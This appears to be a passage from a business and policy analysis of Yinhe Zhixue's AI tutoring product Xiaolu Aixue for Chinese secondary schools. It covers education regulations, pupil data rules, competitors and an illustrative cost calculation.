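The double reduction policy restricts companies that tutor pupils outside school but does not stop schools from buying software for their own lessons. Xinglu Aixue, the brand for homes and private study rooms, is more exposed to the policy because a study room that charges families for courses in school subjects looks much more like tutoring, especially if the pupils are in years 7 to 9.

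### Customers, prices and revenue

When DoNews counted 20 to 30 schools in October 2025, the company was selling mainly to private ones. Private schools are a natural place to start because their owners can usually approve a purchase faster than a public school can, and because the schools compete for fee-paying families, who may like the idea of AI lessons.

On 18 November 2026, 千龙网 repeated the company's running total of more than 500 schools, which was still its latest count. Even if all 500 were current customers, they would make up less than 1 percent of China's more than 60,000 junior and senior high schools.

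The company now says it wants to sell to public and private schools, county high schools, and both weak and prestigious schools, which covers nearly every secondary school in China. Its actual market may be narrower, since at least eight of the 12 schools it names are in counties or county-level cities. Such schools often lose their strongest pupils and teachers to bigger cities, so the promise of good explanations in every classroom has an obvious appeal there.

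Neither the company nor the press coverage gives a price, annual revenue or the number of paying schools, so outsiders can't tell whether the company makes money on each school or subsidises schools to grow. The coverage also reports no outside funding.

### Government support

In April 2025 the Chinese Ministry of Education (2025) and eight other departments issued "opinions" on speeding up digital education. Opinions are policy documents that set a direction for lower levels of government. These call for AI in every part of teaching and mention smart study companions and digital tutors as ways for teachers and machines to work together. This nearly describes Xiaolu Aixue, and the company uses it in its promotional material.

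The opinions also encourage companies to develop teaching materials. ChinaTalk's *AI Education* translates their funding passage, which calls for government, society and business to share the investment, with preference for rural and remote areas where appropriate. Schools are to coordinate their own funds to cover digital education. The passage gives no amount, so a poor county school is officially encouraged to buy software but has no guaranteed money for it.

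ChinaTalk notes that the recommendations are not legally binding and do not change what schools reward. Teachers receive bonuses for exam results, so they have little reason to try anything that might not raise marks.

The same document also centres its plan on a public competitor, a national education platform with courses that follow the national textbooks and suit pupils at different levels. Wuhan University's *China issues guidelines to accelerate education digitalization* (2025) adds that the government wants a national education data centre with unified standards. A head teacher may reasonably ask why the school should pay for lessons that the state provides free. Yinhe Zhixue can answer that its software responds to each pupil, but this advantage may shrink because the policy also aims to make public services more intelligent.

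Local governments can also influence which AI products schools choose. Beijing has an "AI App Supermarket" for primary and secondary schools, which had 23 products for teachers and administrators when ChinaTalk described it. A small company may find it hard to sell to public schools in a city that has already selected other products.

### The 2025 guides on AI in schools

On 12 May 2025 a steering committee of the ministry published two guides. One covers AI literacy, or what pupils should learn about AI itself. According to China Policy's *AI education guidance in elementary and secondary schools*, this guide is meant to set up AI education bases and make AI literacy part of pupils' overall evaluation. That creates demand for courses about AI, but Xiaolu Aixue gains little directly because it uses AI to teach ordinary subjects such as maths.

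The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) matters more to the company. It sets different limits for each age group:

- Primary pupils may not use open-ended content generation on their own, though teachers may use it in class to support a lesson.
- Junior high pupils may, to a moderate extent, examine the logic of what AI generates.
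- Senior high pupils may do inquiry projects that draw on how the technology works.

GMT8 Press' *Prohibit AI ghostwriting for homework* (2025) reports on a guide that bars pupils from submitting copied AI output as homework or exam answers. The guide's strictest age limit does not affect Xiaolu Aixue, which is for secondary schools. A primary-school version would need much tighter control of the conversations, because a tutor that answers any question a child types is close to what the guide forbids young children to use alone.

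Teachers may not substitute generative AI for their core teaching responsibilities, according to People's Daily's *China issues guidelines to promote AI education in primary and secondary schools* (2025). Zou's *Guideline to regulate use of artificial intelligence in schools* (2025) reports that AI may complement human-led teaching but not replace it.

It is hard to say whether Xiaolu Aixue's product complies with the guide, because that can depend on how a school uses it. Explaining a new topic is surely a core part of teaching, and the software's AI lessons do a good deal of it. The company's defence is that the teacher sets the goals and tasks, follows the class and steps in where pupils are stuck. This is convincing if she does so, but if she assigns the AI lesson and spends the period marking at her desk, the software has taken over much of her job.

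### Pupils' data

According to GMT8 Press' *Primary school students are prohibited from using open content creation functions independently* (2025), the guide makes privacy and data security a condition for using generative AI in schools. Teachers and pupils may not enter exam papers, identity details or other sensitive data into these tools. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive and requires a parent's or guardian's consent to process it. These rules cover many pupils in the first two years of junior high.

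A pupil who tells an AI tutor why he has fallen behind might mention an illness or his parents' divorce, and Xiaolu Aixue's long-term memory could store it. A ban on typing sensitive details is hard to enforce when a 13-year-old is talking to a friendly program.

Before buying, a school should find out where the supplier stores the conversations, how long it keeps them, which staff can read them and whether ByteDance can use them to train its models. According to 千龙网, some products from Seewo, a competitor that makes classroom equipment, can process data on the device or on local servers. Phoenix Publishing, another competitor, says its system passes only summaries of a pupil's progress between school and home, not the original records.

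### Registration of education apps

China also requires providers to register education apps with the education authority in their home province, under a system that the ministry and seven other departments introduced in 2019. Providers submit details of themselves, the app and its security arrangements. Schools are supposed to choose registered apps.

Beijing's education commission publishes its register as a "white list". The May 2026 edition has 471 entries, including the pupils' version of Xiaolu Aixue (number 437) and the teachers' version (number 438). Both are Android tablet apps, and Yinhe Zhixue is listed as the provider.

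Registration shows that a product has an identifiable provider and has gone through the filing process, not that pupils learn more with it or that it accurately estimates what they know. The list has no app called Xinglu Aixue, but the partner company that runs that brand may have registered it in another province.

ByteDance's subsidiary Douyin Ltd has two Android tablet apps on the same list, Ai学教师 for teachers and Ai学课堂 for pupils. Judging by their names, they probably come from Aixue, the school product of the Dali years. Their registration does not show that ByteDance still sells them, but it would make a return to classrooms easier.

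### The competition

Yinhe Zhixue's rivals have come to AI lessons from quite different businesses.

| Company | Original business | Main offer to schools | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yinhe Zhixue | AI learning software for schools | AI lessons, practice and progress tracking on tablets | More than 500 schools in total, 24 regions |
| iFlytek | Speech recognition | Classroom software with teacher and pupil devices | Market leader; no school count in the coverage |
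| Seewo | Interactive classroom screens | Lesson preparation and teaching tools that work with its screens | No school count in the coverage |
| Youdao | Online dictionary | Lessons, homework, marking and exam analysis | No school count in the coverage |
| Zuoyebang | Homework help for families | Lessons, homework, exams and supervised self-study | More than 1,500 schools, over 20 regions |
| Phoenix Publishing | Textbooks and other books | Teaching materials, AI marking and personal practice | More than 150 schools in Jiangsu |

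iFlytek and Seewo have the advantage of equipment. A school that already has Seewo's screens can add its AI tools without teaching staff an entirely new system. Seewo's parent company, CVTE, had revenue of 24.35 billion yuan and a profit of 1.01 billion in 2025, according to DoNews. Those figures cover the whole group, but they show that it could afford to sell school software cheaply for years.

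Youdao, owned by the internet company NetEase, is strongest on homework, exams and data for several levels of management. Its commitment to schools is a little less certain because in December 2025 it announced it would change from an education technology company into a provider of AI applications for learning and advertising.

Zuoyebang showed its complete school system for the first time on 30 October 2026, less than two weeks before the news of Chen's essay. 凤凰网's *作业帮亮相中国教育装备展* (2026), which reads like company copy, says the system runs on Zuoyebang's own model and a bank of more than 3.3 billion questions. The claimed total of over 1,500 schools probably includes customers of Yunsi Zhixue (云思智学), Zuoyebang's existing school business, because Zuoyebang built the new system partly from that business.

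One part of Zuoyebang's system, an AI learning centre offered to schools for evening study and after-school care, competes directly with Xiaolu Aixue. Each pupil has a device that explains questions, marks work and plans practice. The company says pupils' "learning effect" improved by more than 42 percent, and attributes the figure to a certification by a government research institute. The article does not explain what the percentage measures or what it is relative to, so it can't be compared with the results of randomised trials.

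扬子晚报's *太智能了！智羚AI落地课堂* (2026), a very favourable newspaper report on Phoenix Publishing's Zhiling (智羚) platform, describes a machine that marks a whole class's paper homework in ten minutes and writes the corrections on the original sheets. The platform then produces a practice paper for each pupil based on their mistakes. The report gives the machine's accuracy as over 98 percent.

Machine marking of paper exercises suits Chinese schools well because pupils prepare for and take their exams on paper. They can keep their usual exercise books while the school gets data on their mistakes. However, the machine can assess only finished work, whereas a tablet can respond while a pupil is still stuck. Paper may be good enough for a school that mainly wants less marking.

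Phoenix is also concentrated in one province. It reports more than 150,000 teachers and pupils across its 150-odd schools, or about 1,000 per school, which suggests that many of the schools use it widely. Yinhe Zhixue has an average of about 21 schools in each of its 24 regions, if its total is right. It has to train teachers and solve problems over far greater distances, and it says its work with schools includes managing progress and rearranging timetables, which takes people as well as software.

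### What a school pays for

The registered versions of Xiaolu Aixue run only on tablets, so a school needs enough tablets for its pupils as well as the software. 新浪浙江's commercial notice advises schools not to compare tablets by price alone, but to consider the lessons, the teachers' work and management after the purchase, including training, accounts, classroom discipline and privacy.

Suppose, for example, that a school buys tablets for 600 pupils and keeps them for three years. Yinhe Zhixue's prices are not public, so the prices here are assumptions.

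| Cost | Assumption | Per pupil, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 1,500 yuan each, used for three years | 500 yuan |
| Lessons and software | Annual licence | 300 yuan |
| Teacher training | 60,000 yuan a year for the school | 100 yuan |
| Accounts, repairs and data management | 90,000 yuan a year for the school | 150 yuan |
| Total | | 1,050 yuan |

The school would spend 630,000 yuan a year, or about 1.9 million over three years, and less than half of that would go on tablets. If 80 percent of the pupils used the product regularly, each regular user would cost

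1,050 / 0.80 ≈ 1,310 yuan a year

A tablet that was 300 yuan cheaper would cut the total to 950 yuan per pupil. But if it was slow or broke often, and regular use fell to 70 percent, each regular user would cost

950 / 0.70 ≈ 1,360 yuan a year

The cheaper tablet would then be the worse buy. Schools that calculate cost per user are also tempted to set quotas, such as the 60 questions a month in Henan, because compulsory use makes that cost look lower.

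It also explains why Zuoyebang launched a tablet for teachers alone, which it presents as a cheaper way to start. In the example, the pupils' tablets cost 900,000 yuan. Tablets for 40 teachers would cost 120,000 yuan, even at twice the price of a pupil's device. Pupils would lose the personal AI tutor, but teachers would still get help with marking and preparation, and the school would have far fewer unused tablets if it stopped after a year.

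Parents may have other objections. The notice acknowledges that many will see a school tablet as one more screen, and advises schools to explain what the child does on it and how the teacher follows the work. Locking the device addresses parents' worry about games, but it doesn't reduce the time a child spends looking at it.

### Can a small company compete?

Yinhe Zhixue's best selling point is that it organises the whole lesson around pupils working at their own pace. Its larger rivals mostly started with tools for teachers or equipment for classrooms. A county high school with large classes and a wide range of ability may gain more from self-paced lessons than from another tool for making slides. Chen's team has also sold to schools before, and because the company has no registered outside shareholders, he can decide how long to wait for a profit.

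A small company no longer needs to build its own language model. Guan reports that by mid-2025 most large Chinese models could score above 130 out of 150 on the maths paper of the university entrance exam. Models have improved greatly since then. Several suppliers can therefore provide a model that is good enough at secondary school maths, and a small company can spend its money on lessons, questions and support.

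But this helps its competitors just as much. If everyone can license a capable model, schools will choose by price, content, existing equipment and service, and the larger companies are ahead on most of these. Zuoyebang's learning centre suggests they can copy the self-paced part too. Yinhe Zhixue also lost its chief executive in October 2026, the senior manager who knew the market leader from the inside.

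Yinhe Zhixue's reliance on ByteDance is another weakness. ByteDance could raise the price of Doubao, withdraw the version that Yinhe Zhixue has tuned, or sell its own product to the same schools. It already reaches many families through its learning app, Doubao Aixue, which had nearly 7.5 million monthly users in May 2025, according to Guan. Pupils who can get explanations from that app at home may see less reason to use a similar tutor at school.

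AI services have also changed suddenly before. During the university entrance exam in June 2025, Doubao and other AI assistants blocked questions about the exam and suspended their tools for solving photographed problems. Preventing cheating was a good reason to do this. The block applied to public apps, and Guan does not report whether it affected companies that license the models. Still, a school that relied on such a service for revision would want to know beforehand what its supplier could switch off in exam season.

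ByteDance has reasons not to cut off Yinhe Zhixue and take its schools. It earns money from the whole education industry through its cloud service, Volcengine, where online school education used 12 times as many tokens in May 2025 as in December 2024. Treating one customer this way would alarm the others. In 2021, ByteDance also dismissed staff who worked with schools. Selling to schools one at a time may not appeal much to a company used to apps with millions of users.

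Yinhe Zhixue could replace Doubao with another model if it had to. The tutoring company New Oriental said in 2025 that it had no plans to develop its own large model, and it combines open models such as DeepSeek with its own technology. Yinhe Zhixue's learning engine, question bank and lessons would probably work with another model too. The company would have to tune the new model and retest the tutor in every subject, which could take months.

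Dependence on ByteDance is therefore a risk, but probably not the greatest one. Winning a school is expensive, and Yinhe Zhixue has to keep it for several years to recover the money, while bigger companies offer the same school a cheaper way to start. The most useful figure it could publish is the share of schools that paid again after their first year. The total of 500 would mainly be a count of trials if most schools left, but if most paid again, a small company with a few hundred schools could do well without threatening iFlytek.
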